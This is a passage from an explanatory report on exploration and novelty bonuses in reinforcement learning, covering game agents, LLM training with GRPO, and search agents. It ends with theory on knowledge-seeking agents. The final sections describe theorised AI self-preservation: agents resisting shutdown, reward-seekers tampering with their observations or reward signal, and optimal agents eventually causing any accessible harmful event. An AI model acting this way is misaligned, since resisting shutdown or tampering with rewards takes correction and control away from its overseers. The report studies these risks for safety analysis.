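Chen and colleagues developed Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) to adjust the weight automatically. Their aim is to maximise the combined reward subject to the condition that the policy earns as much task reward as the best possible policy would. Since nobody knows that maximum, EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its performance instead. The mixed policy maximises

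(1 + α) × task reward + intrinsic reward

where a larger α makes the bonus matter less. Training alternates between two stages:

1. The mixed policy acts, and the program uses its experience to improve the task-only policy until progress stops.
2. The task-only policy acts, and the program uses its experience to improve the mixed policy until progress stops.

After the second stage, the program compares how much task reward the two policies earn. It raises α if the mixed policy earns less and lowers α if it earns more. Each policy learns from the other's experience, which works only if the two behave similarly, so the program limits how different they can become.

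In the grid world with the distracting corridor, α fell at first, then rose after the agent found the task reward. EIPO outperformed the agents with and without an ordinary RND bonus. Across the 61 Atari games, it had a 65% probability of outscoring the algorithm without a bonus and a 59% probability of outscoring the version with linear decay. It also roughly matched RND in the games where RND was useful, so the gain didn't come from giving up exploration.

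If neither policy has found any task reward, EIPO's comparison gives no basis for changing α, and the agent may keep following a useless bonus. EIPO's gains were also less consistent in preliminary tests with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, possibly because the starting value of α needs to suit the bonus.

### Training a new policy on the explorer's data

A novelty bonus may not fade by itself, although designers often expect it to. Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Pretraining for Online RL*, measured the RND bonus as a simulated four-legged robot navigated a maze and as a robotic hand moved an object. The bonus didn't approach zero in either task, and in the maze it rose during training. An agent that keeps reaching new places can keep earning a large bonus, even after it has collected enough data to learn the task.

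They illustrate the problem with an agent that has to get around a wall. Its initial data demonstrate a long route over the wall, but there is a shorter route underneath. Without a bonus, the agent stayed near the long route. With a count bonus and a coefficient of 5, it explored widely enough to reach the goal by going under the wall, but the policy that maximised the combined reward no longer headed for the goal.

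To solve this, the team lets this policy collect data, then trains a new policy from scratch on the task reward alone. They call the second step offline retraining because the new policy learns from stored experience without acting in the environment. In the wall example, the new policy found the shorter route.

The new policy can't try actions to check its value estimates, so the learning method has to be pessimistic about actions that the data don't cover. When the team used a standard method instead, the value estimates grew without limit in one task and the policy failed. For harder tasks, the team also trained more often on the rare experiences that had earned a reward.

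They added exploration and offline retraining to three existing algorithms:

| Algorithm and tasks | Average without offline retraining | Average with it |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, six robotic manipulation tasks | 66.7 | 84.3 |
| Cal-QL, the same six tasks with less training | 65.6 | 75.0 |
| RLPD with RND, two walking and running tasks | 27.5 | 73.0 |

The first two algorithms started without an exploration bonus, so their improvements of 26% and 14% combine the effects of better data and retraining. RLPD already had the RND bonus, so its 165% improvement is better evidence for retraining itself, although that figure comes from only two tasks with five runs each. The method can also lower scores, as in one kitchen task where the Cal-QL score fell from 85 to 71.6.

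To check whether the benefit came from starting afresh, Mark and colleagues also trained a new policy on the same data but kept the bonus in its reward. It did much worse than the policy trained on the task reward alone, so removing the bonus accounted for much of the gain. Retraining takes additional computation, and the result can be sensitive to the settings of the offline method. But it needs no further experience, which matters when experience comes from a physical robot.

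### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Another solution is to pay the bonus in a form that can't make a different policy best. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, build on a result that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

when it moves from s to s′. Suppose two rooms have potentials of 0.5 and 0.6, and γ is 0.99. Moving to the second room pays 0.094 and moving back costs 0.105. A round trip loses about 0.01 after discounting, so the agent can't profit from going back and forth.

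Over a longer journey, each potential that the agent receives on entering a state cancels when it leaves. The discounted total is

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

where T is the number of steps. If the last state has a potential of zero, the total depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same total, so the policy with the highest task return still has the highest combined return.

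Curiosity bonuses don't fit this formula directly because they depend on the agent's history. Lidayan and colleagues extend it by defining the potential over the whole history, for example as the number of different states the agent has visited. They prove that if this potential never falls and has an upper limit, the best policy for the task is still the best at the end of training. Such a potential eventually levels off, after which the bonus is almost constant whatever the agent does.

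*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) modifies an existing bonus. The agent receives bonuses as usual during an episode, and the program subtracts their total value at the end. The paper proves that this leaves the best policies unchanged in episodic tasks. Because later rewards are discounted, the deduction must be larger than the bonus it cancels. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step takes a deduction of about 1.2 at the end of a 20-step episode and about 23,000 at the end of a 1,000-step episode.

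Forbes and colleagues found that this kept the agent from ever earning a point in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Taking each bonus back one step later worked better but still scored significantly lower than plain RND. Both methods preserve the best policy in theory, but the agent still has to find it, and cancelling the bonuses can remove the help it needs.

The team's method, ADOPS, changes the bonus only when it would alter which actions are best for the task. It uses separate estimates of task and bonus returns. If an action is worse for the task than the agent's usual choice, the program lowers the bonus until the action is also worse overall. If the action is at least as good for the task, the program raises the bonus where necessary. One version phased in these corrections as the estimates became more accurate, and scored significantly higher than RND over 20 runs. The proof assumes accurate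 value estimates and a learning algorithm that settles on a suitable policy, so it doesn't guarantee the result for a real agent.

### When a bonus is redundant

A task that already rewards progress may not need a bonus, but frequent reward alone doesn't settle the matter. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested this on the invisible-path game. They used a bonus called E3B, which pays for observations unlike those earlier in the same episode. The table gives the success rates of RetNet, one of the networks with memory, averaged over ten runs:

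| Task reward | Without a bonus | With E3B |
|---|---|---|
| Only for reaching the goal | 16% | 56% |
| Also 0.1 for each step forward along the path | 75% | 61% |
| Also a tiny payment for re-entering familiar tiles | 7% | 55% |

In the version with a reward for moving forward, the network learned from that reward what it had to remember, so the E3B bonus was redundant and even harmful. It lowered the success rates of four of the five networks with memory. Rewards for familiar tiles were just as frequent, but the network learned nothing useful from them, so the bonus still helped.

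A second bonus, NovelD, was an exception. It rewards only the first visit to a place in each episode, and it interfered less with the forward reward, raising one network's success rate from 67% to 82%. A bonus also can't replace memory. With reward only at the goal, E3B raised the success rate of a GRU, an older type of memory network, only from 14% to 18%. E3B had almost no effect in another game, where the agent had to repeat a sequence that appeared on a fixed schedule, because exploring couldn't reveal anything more.

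An exploration bonus can work even when it is smaller than the penalty for exploring. When Malegaonkar and colleagues penalized the agent 1/128 for each step off the path, every network stopped exploring and never reached the goal, although the penalty didn't change the best policy. Adding the NovelD bonus restored learning, even though it was only about 0.3 times the penalty per step. These results come from small games with one learning algorithm, so they may not hold for every task.

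### What remains after removal

Setting the bonus coefficient to zero removes the reward for novelty but doesn't change the policy, whose weights still reflect the earlier training. If the designer stops training at that moment, the policy will behave exactly as it did before.

Further training on the task reward can change the weights, but it directly encourages or discourages only behaviour that affects the return. If an agent spends ten unnecessary steps in a side room before reaching a goal worth 1, the detour reduces the discounted return by almost 10% when γ is 0.99, so training discourages it. If looking into the room doesn't reduce the return, the habit may remain. Training also can't correct a response to a situation that no longer comes up, such as a kind of room the agent has stopped visiting.

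Offline retraining goes further because the new policy starts with fresh weights and never receives the bonus. But it still learns from data the curious policy collected, and pessimistic methods favour actions those data cover. When several actions are equally good for the task, the new policy could therefore pick up some of the curious policy's exploratory behaviour.

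## Exploration bonuses in the training of language models

Unlike most of the agents described so far, which began training knowing nothing about their task, a language model starts reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge, because it has first learned to predict text. Developers then train it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths exercises and coding tasks. Rewards on the hardest of these problems are rare, as they are in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and researchers have tried many of the same remedies.

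### Why the model stops trying new answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes writing as a decision process. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. The reward usually comes only after the last token.

With GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the model answers each question several times. The program then gives each answer an advantage:

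advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one of eight answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong answer has one of about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. For a question that the model gets right once in a thousand attempts, all eight answers are wrong more than 99% of the time.

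As training reinforces the answers that worked, the model's later attempts become more alike, which leaves it fewer chances to find something better. Researchers usually measure this by the entropy of the next token, and they call a fall in that entropy "entropy collapse". In a training log published in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the entropy of a search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages.

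*No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to such training runs:

performance = −a exp(H) + b

Here H is the entropy, and a and b are constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, reaching a maximum of b − a when H is zero.

The lost variety matters when a model gets many attempts at a question. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is right. *OrderGrad* (2026) cites an experiment by Yue and colleagues in which the original model's pass@k overtook the trained model's as k increased. In *Count Counts* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues saw variety shrink within a single run. When they extended GRPO training from 120 to 260 steps, average accuracy on maths rose from 40.5% to 41.0%, but pass@k fell from 65.8% to 61.6%.

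### Entropy bonuses

The simplest remedy is to reward the policy for staying random:

objective = task reward + β × (sum of the next-token entropies)

An entropy bonus helps in many games and robotics tasks but does little for language models. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, found only minimal gains from adding one to GRPO.

Shen's explanation is that a language model has too many bad options. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, so the bonus raises the probability of tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense in context. Shen derives a limit on how much reward the trained policy can lose. If there is only one best answer, the bonus adds this term to the limit:

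β × (length of the answer) × log(number of possible tokens)

With β = 0.001, the bonus can add at most about 0.23 over a game of 100 moves with 10 options per move, but about 11.5 over an answer of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. A right answer is worth 1, so the second limit is too large to guarantee anything. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

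Shen's alternative computes entropy only over the model's most probable tokens. It also adjusts β automatically to keep that entropy within a chosen range, because with a constant β the entropy began to fluctuate wildly after about 200 steps. This method consistently beat the baselines on several maths benchmarks. Entropy can also rise too high. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an "entropy explosion", in which the policy becomes so random that noise swamps the learning signal.

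### Rewarding improbable answers

An entropy bonus depends on the whole range of tokens the model might have written, so it is the same whichever one the model picks. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, instead reward the particular answer for being improbable:

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(token t given the question and earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens and π is the probability the model gave each one. If every token had a probability of 0.9, B is about 0.11, and if every token had a probability of 0.5, it is 0.69. The total reward for an answer with task reward r is

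r + β × min(|r|/κ, αB)

where α scales the bonus and κ caps it at a fraction of the task reward. Without the cap, the model could earn more by writing strange answers than by writing right ones. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn −1, β and α are 1, and κ is 3. Right answers then total between 1 and 1.33, and wrong ones between −1 and −0.67. Among wrong answers, the model's most confident mistakes get the lowest reward.

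The cap gives less protection when every answer in a group is wrong. If two wrong answers have total rewards of −0.9 and −0.7, GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so their advantages become −1 and +1. Training then favours the second answer only because it was less probable. This might stop the model repeating a mistake, but nothing indicates that the new answer is closer to being right.

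Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, on about 17,000 maths problems. The bonus raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 23.3% and pass@16 from 41.9% to 48.5%. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so the gain in pass@16 equals about two problems.

The gain depended on withdrawing the bonus. With a constant β, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. A linear decay gave 48.7%, and the best schedule, which kept β high at first and then dropped it abruptly, gave 50.6%. Removing the bonus had hurt the *Montezuma's Revenge* agent of Forbes and colleagues, but that agent then had only very rare task rewards to learn from.

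The bonus also kept the model's confidence informative. Early in ordinary GRPO training, the model assigned higher probability on average to right answers than to wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappeared. With the bonus, it lasted throughout training.

Dai and colleagues worked with PPO, an older algorithm that also estimates the value of unfinished answers. They trained several value estimators and rewarded disagreement among them. Average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.5% with four estimators and 48.6% with sixteen, but barely changed with two. The disagreement shrank steadily during training, as a novelty bonus should.

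*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method for training without answer labels. The method also rewards improbable reasoning, but subtracts a penalty so that a few extremely improbable tokens can't dominate the reward.

### Counting with coin flips

Dai and colleagues first tried counting visits by hashing a numerical summary of each answer. Most answers got the same or neighbouring codes, so the counts were little help in identifying new reasoning.

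The method in *Count Counts* replaces the table of codes with a neural network. Each time a state occurs, the program draws 20 random values of +1 or −1, and the network trains to predict them. As with the random targets of Fang and colleagues, the network can do no better than output the average of the draws for that state, so its squared output gives an estimate of 1/N after N visits:

1/N ≈ (1/d) ‖f(s)‖²

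where f(s) is the network's output and d is the number of coins, here 20. The state here is the text so far, as represented inside a second copy of the language model, so similar passages share a count.

The program selects the 30% of tokens with the highest estimates of 1/N and keeps only those that occur in runs of several in a row. It also excludes material unrelated to the problem, because the model could otherwise earn the bonus with pointless repetition, unnecessary code or rare characters. It then adds up the remaining estimates, divides the sum by the length of the answer and takes the square root.

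Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on six maths benchmarks, with k between 8 and 256:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 60.5% |
| GRPO | 40.5% | 65.8% |
| GRPO with the bonus | 42.2% | 67.4% |
| GRPO with the bonus, unrelated material included | 38.9% | 63.8% |
| DAPO, a refinement of GRPO | 42.2% | 66.9% |
| DAPO with the bonus | 44.9% | 69.0% |

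The bonus helped only after the researchers had removed the easiest ways to exploit it. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. On Spider, a benchmark outside the training data, the bonus raised GRPO's accuracy from 74.7% to 78.0%. But the bonus didn't restore the variety that training had removed. With 16 attempts per problem, the original model solved 94.6% of Spider's problems, compared with 82.9% after GRPO and 85.6% after GRPO with the bonus.

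The method adds the bonus to an answer's advantage and limits the change to half the advantage's size. If every answer to a question is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so the limit is zero too. The bonus can therefore favour an unusual solution over a common one, but it can't guide the model towards its first success on a question, which was the purpose of the bonuses for video games.

### Comparing answers within a group

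Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty from the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. They average these over the answer to get a vector h. For a group of answers to the same question, the bonus is

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = cI + (sum of hhᵀ over the group)

where I is the identity matrix and c is a small constant. The matrix Σ records how much of the group points in each direction, and dividing by it makes common directions worth less. Suppose h has only two entries and c is 1. If seven answers have h = (1, 0) and one has h = (0, 1), each of the seven earns 1/8 and the odd one out earns 1/2.

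The program builds a new Σ for every batch, so the bonus measures only how an answer differs from the others in its batch. Similar answers in earlier batches don't reduce it. The bonus is therefore closer to the within-episode novelty of Never Give Up than to a lifetime count.

On AIME 2024, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the bonus did as well with 80 attempts as the same model trained with plain GRPO did with 256. With many attempts, plain GRPO did worse than the original model, while the bonus preserved or improved the original model's results. With few attempts, the bonus slightly reduced accuracy.

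In a separate test without training, Tuyls and colleagues used the measure to pick a varied set of answers to send to the checker. This helped the strongest models most and sometimes hurt weak ones such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B. It also failed when they sampled the model's answers very randomly, perhaps because incoherent answers look novel too.

*ExTra* (2026) uses a simpler measure that needs no additional training, the distance between numerical summaries of the answers' text. Such summaries may be too crude to tell lines of reasoning apart, which is how Dai and colleagues explained the failure of the hash counts.

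### Losses that maths scores don't reveal

The researchers measured these gains on tests of maths and database queries, the skills they were training. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) also tested general knowledge, logic and instruction following. They added a random network distillation bonus to DAPO, computed from the model's internal numbers. The model's answers became more varied, but it did slightly worse at maths than with DAPO alone, and slightly worse on the general tests than the original model.

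They argue that the task reward depends on only a small part of what the model knows. A model could forget most of Wikipedia and still get full marks in maths, so training cannot detect or repair damage elsewhere. The damage occurred even though they gave the bonus only for right answers. Giving it for all answers made training unstable, as the model produced what they call "novel garbage".

Their remedy resembles the offline retraining of Mark and colleagues. An explorer model trains with the novelty bonus, and a separate student learns from its work:

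1. The explorer trains for 200 steps with the bonus.
2. A program keeps its right answers, discards those that run too long or repeat themselves, and selects the shortest for each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. The student learns to imitate these answers.
4. The student trains for another 100 steps on correctness alone.

On three models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, the student beat DAPO at maths even when DAPO trained for four times as many steps. Spreading the same amount of training over several rounds improved the results further. The student also avoided the losses on the general tests. Both the filtering and the final training mattered, since the method scored slightly below DAPO on AIME 2024 without either. The explorer's written reasoning tended to support its final answers less well as training went on, which is another reason to keep the explorer separate from the model people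 will use.

### Varied reasoning is different from new information

All these bonuses reward a model for writing something unusual. Zhang and colleagues point out in *Count Counts* that a model solving a self-contained maths problem has no outside world to explore. The result of each action is fully predictable, because the next state is just the current text plus the token the model chose. A new line of reasoning may lead to a new answer, but it doesn't give the model access to anything new, such as a file or a password.

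This changes when the model can use tools, because a search or a command returns text that the model didn't write. A novelty bonus could then reward it for reading unfamiliar documents. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested such a bonus on an agent that looks up paragraphs to answer questions. The agent received a reward of 1 for a right answer and another 0.1 if no other attempt in the training batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs.

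On one group of test questions, the agent could solve four that the original model couldn't but could no longer solve three others, a net gain of one. An agent trained only on right answers gained more. The paper suggests that the bonus added little because the original model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem. An agent could also get the bonus by retrieving one irrelevant extra paragraph, since that is enough to make a set unique.

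### Rewarding searches that help

Most of the 2026 work on search agents rewards information only if it bears on the question. *CIGPO* (2026) measures how much each piece of evidence raises the probability of the right answer:

reward = log p(right answer after reading) − log p(right answer before reading)

A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities, so the measure stays the same as the agent learns. If one document raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, a second leaves it unchanged and a third raises it to 0.8, the rewards are 1.39, 0 and 0.69. They add up to log(0.8/0.1), or 2.08, so learning the same thing in smaller steps earns nothing extra, as with information gain.

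Unlike the information gain that VIME approximates, this reward requires the designer to know the answer in advance, and it does not count anything else the agent learns. An agent that reads a company's payroll to find out when the company was founded gets no reward for learning the salaries, but it also loses nothing unless the designer limits the number of searches or penalizes them.

Other methods use the same name for different quantities. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), an earlier method took the probability from the model being trained instead of from a frozen copy. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the model's confidence in the right answer after reading the retrieved documents with its confidence after reading random ones, and notes that this is not information gain in Shannon's sense. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures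 the overlap between the retrieved text and the right answer.

*InfoPO* (2026) comes closer to rewarding information in general. It hides an observation from the model and calculates how much this changes the probability of the model's next action. This calculation doesn't require a known answer, so in principle it could reward any observation that changes what the agent does, useful or not. In the paper's tests, high rewards occurred mainly on steps relevant to the task.

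A reward for useful information can improve results considerably. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) compares an agent trained with such a reward to Search-R1, an earlier agent trained to use a search engine. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the new agent answered 41.4% correctly with two rounds of searching, against 32.4% for Search-R1. Its score rose to 42.6% with four rounds and did not improve with eight.

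### Teaching a model to ask good questions

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, tested whether skill at gathering information carries over to new tasks. Their method, PAPRIKA, uses ten groups of text-based tasks in which the model must find something out. The tasks include playing twenty questions, Wordle and Minesweeper, solving a murder mystery, and identifying the best of a set of slot machines.

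Despite the title, the method has no curiosity bonus. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted most tasks 20 times. For each task, the method paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with one that failed or took much longer. The model first learned to imitate good attempts, then trained on the pairs to favour the better attempt over the worse one. Both stages used stored attempts instead of continuous trial and error. Training on all ten groups of tasks raised the model's average success rate by 47% relative to its starting rate, and the model needed fewer turns. Its scores on standard tests of knowledge and maths hardly changed.

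To test transfer, the team trained the model on nine groups of tasks and tested it on the tenth. Success on the slot machines rose from 42.25% to 62.25%, although that test set contained only one task. Success also rose in the other held-out groups that the paper highlights, but only minimally in Mastermind, a code-breaking game.

Tajwar and colleagues contrast their aim with intrinsic motivation. They want the model to gather only the information it needs to solve the task, and they favor quick successes, which discourages unnecessary questions. But every task in the set required the model to find something out, so the tests show that it learned to ask useful questions in unfamiliar settings. They don't show whether it would keep asking when the answers were of no use.

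In a separate experiment, the team used an exploration bonus outside the model to choose which tasks it practised. A program favoured groups of tasks on which results varied a lot, and added a count-based bonus for groups it had seldom tried. After three rounds, success at twenty questions was 1.4 percentage points higher than when tasks were chosen at random.

### What developers disclose

Several of these methods come from companies. Dai and Zhang worked with colleagues at Tencent, Shen works at Ant Group, and Tuyls and colleagues include researchers at Microsoft. But a published experiment on a small open model doesn't show that a company uses the method in its products.

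Yang and colleagues report that PPO and GRPO dominate current training pipelines. DeepSeek, for example, used GRPO with checkable answers to train its R1 model. Standard GRPO contains no reward for novelty, but developers can add one without changing the rest of the algorithm, so knowing which algorithm a company uses isn't enough to tell whether it rewards novelty. None of this research establishes whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google does so when training the models it releases. Anyone assessing one of those models would need to ask the developer which rewards it used, including any given to a separate explorer whose answers went into the training data.

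## Judging an agent that values knowledge above all

Developers of search agents reward information when it helps to answer a question. Theorists use the term "knowledge-seeking agent" for the opposite extreme, an agent whose only goal is to learn about its environment. Nobody has built one for the real world, but its goal is precise enough for theorists to work out how it would treat its own sensors, its off switch and the people around it.

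### Seeking surprise or seeking information

The idea grew out of AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It therefore depends on someone to supply the rewards. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) removed this dependence by replacing the rewards with a utility, a score the agent computes from its own history.

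Let w(ν) be the probability the agent gives to environment ν, and ν(e) the probability of observation e in that environment. The agent's overall prediction is the weighted average

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

After observing e, the agent multiplies each w(ν) by ν(e)/ξ(e), so environments that predicted e well gain probability. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give two versions of Orseau's utility:

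utility = −ξ(e), or utility = −log ξ(e)

Both are higher for less probable observations. The second is the observation's surprise, and its expected value is the entropy of the agent's prediction, so theorists call an agent that maximizes it the entropy-seeking agent.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, defined an information-seeking agent, which scores the fall in its own uncertainty:

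utility = entropy of w before e − entropy of w after e

The expected reduction in an agent's uncertainty about its environment equals the information gain that VIME approximates. Expected surprise is higher by the randomness that would remain if the agent knew which environment it was in, so the two are equal when every possible environment is deterministic. Suppose there are eight equally likely deterministic environments, and a lamp comes on in four of them. Whether or not the lamp comes on, the surprise is 1 bit and the agent's uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2, so an agent rewarded for surprise and one rewarded for reducing its uncertainty score the same.

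Of the two agents, only the entropy-seeking one has the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent can get stuck watching a screen of random symbols. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau acknowledged that his 2011 agent might watch a detuned television forever.

Aslanides and colleagues ran simplified versions of these agents in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. One tile held a dispenser that paid out with probability 3/4. In one test, the agents knew everything about the maze except where the dispenser was. Once they had found it, its payouts were the only thing they couldn't predict, and the entropy-seeking agents stayed there. The information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn, so it wandered at random and saw slightly more of the maze.

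In another test the agents also had to learn the maze's layout, and the information-seeking agent explored considerably more than the others. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored the rewards and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440.

### What it learns, and whether it ever finishes

Orseau proved that his 2011 agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for certain ways of weighting the future. This means that the gap between what the agent achieves from its current position and the best possible result from there shrinks to zero. The proof covers only deterministic environments.

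Orseau and colleagues studied the information-seeking agent in all environments whose probabilities a program can compute, including random ones. They showed that the agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. This is a stronger result than predicting the consequences of its own routine, which many agents can do. A robot that always turns left, for example, may predict every left turn perfectly without learning what is on the right.

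An agent that predicts accurately still cannot be certain. A law that has held every day so far might change next year, and no observation made today can rule this out. The agent can only give such possibilities less and less weight.

The agent's total information gain cannot on average exceed the entropy of its initial beliefs, as with the coin of unknown bias. This limit can be finite even when there are infinitely many possible environments, as in the alarm example of Viteri and colleagues. But if the nth environment has probability proportional to 1/(n log² n), starting from n = 2, the entropy is infinite and there is no such limit.

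Even when the total information is finite, the agent can still be dangerous after it has learned most of it. An agent with several goals might skip the last thousandth of a bit to pursue something else, but an agent with only one goal has nothing to weigh it against. If the only remaining information is in a locked building, its best action is to get inside. It becomes indifferent only when no action offers any expected gain, like the agent that wandered through the known maze.

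These results describe ideal agents with unlimited computing power. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a program can approximate nearly optimal behaviour for both kinds of agent if the agent plans for a limited lifetime. The program's provisional answers eventually settle on a good one, but in general nobody can tell when they have.

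### Why it has little use for false observations

An agent that cares about its observations might find it easier to fake them than to change the world. Ring and Orseau studied this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. A robot with this device could make its camera show anything.

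They argue that three kinds of ideal agent would use the box:

- A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It does this at the latest when the probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, that probability is two-thirds.
- A goal-seeking agent recognises success by its observations, so it shows itself the observations that count as success.
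- A prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each correct forecast, so it feeds itself a sequence that is easy to forecast.

The knowledge-seeking agent can't use this shortcut, because it learns nothing from a display it told the box to show, and the display hides the rest of the world. Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal an agent can't fake in this way.

Ring and Orseau argue for this but don't fully prove it. Their argument covers an ideal agent that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They also claim only that the agent won't use the box consistently, so it might still use it occasionally. And they used the 2011 goal of seeking improbable observations. If the box could draw on a source of real randomness, an agent with that goal could satisfy it by observing noise, which Orseau concedes one could call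 self-delusion. The information-seeking agent would gain nothing from that noise either.

The argument also depends on the knowledge-seeking agent computing its utility from its own beliefs. An agent trained with an exploration bonus instead receives a number from another program. If it came to value that number, it would be a reward-seeking agent in Ring and Orseau's sense, and it could satisfy its goal by tampering with the number, without learning anything.

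### Why it would resist being switched off

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, so the agent can in effect die. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can use it to get maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact. Under the simple conditions they examine, its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code.

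A knowledge-seeking agent must keep finding things it can't predict. It can't do that if something replaces its program, so it too tries to survive, though survival alone doesn't satisfy it. Ring and Orseau expect the risk of death to make the agent somewhat more timid.

A permanent shutdown would end the agent's learning, so if it expects to learn another 40 bits, staying on is worth 40 bits to it. It should accept a pause if it expects to learn more afterwards, for example because engineers are installing a better telescope. It has no reason to accept a shutdown just because its owners want one.

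The result on traps supports the same conclusion. Orseau and colleagues show that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. The agent values gaining knowledge, and it can gain none in a place where nothing ever changes, even though its forecasts there would all be correct. It would also gain none after a permanent shutdown.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, because it behaves as its designers specified. This is an advantage over an agent that deceives itself, but it doesn't make the agent safe for people, since its specification includes nothing about them.

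### An agent that has to try everything

A reward-seeking agent can also explore without limit if its designers require it to always find the best policy. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that if an agent meets this requirement, in the sense of being strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then any given event will, with probability 1, eventually happen or become inaccessible.

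An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could follow a fixed plan and cause the event with at least some minimum probability. A program must be able to carry out the plan in a set number of steps. An event is inaccessible when no such opportunity remains.

The proof needs one assumption about the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven". Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the assumption is that no sequence of actions leads to a future in which they stay close to 1 forever. If one did, the agent could follow it and would then have nothing to gain from further experiments.

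One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he couldn't be sure he wasn't missing something wonderful. An agent with the guarantee can't leave such a question open. Suppose it tries a plan seven times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. Another computable world behaves the same way until the eighth attempt, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it would also stop at seven in the other one and fall short of the best policy, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore try again, and the same reasoning applies after every later attempt.

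If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of causing the event, the chance that it hasn't happened is at most 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500. This chance approaches zero as the attempts continue.

Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the agent's own destruction. Either the agent is eventually destroyed, or it becomes "incapacitated", meaning it loses every means of destroying itself. They point out that a chess program loses nothing if it can't destroy itself, but an autopilot would lose a great deal of control. The theorem covers any event, so a designer could also apply it to the agent deleting a company's records or injuring a bystander.

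A slightly weaker result holds for agents whose performance becomes optimal only on average over time. For these agents, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

The theorem doesn't indicate how long any of this takes, and it doesn't cover an ordinary agent trained with random network distillation, which has no guarantee of becoming optimal in every computable world. It isn't about agents that seek only knowledge either, but it is relevant to them because two of the known agents with such guarantees, BayesExp and Inq, explore by temporarily following a knowledge-seeking policy. A pure knowledge-seeking agent would have its own reason to avoid a trap it recognised, but it could still enter one it didn't foresee.

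### Giving up the guarantee

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI lacks the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can always take a safe action with a reward of 0.5. A second action gives no reward until some unknown date, after which it always gives a reward of 1. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to that date never coming and 1/4 to it having already come. The discount factor is 0.9.

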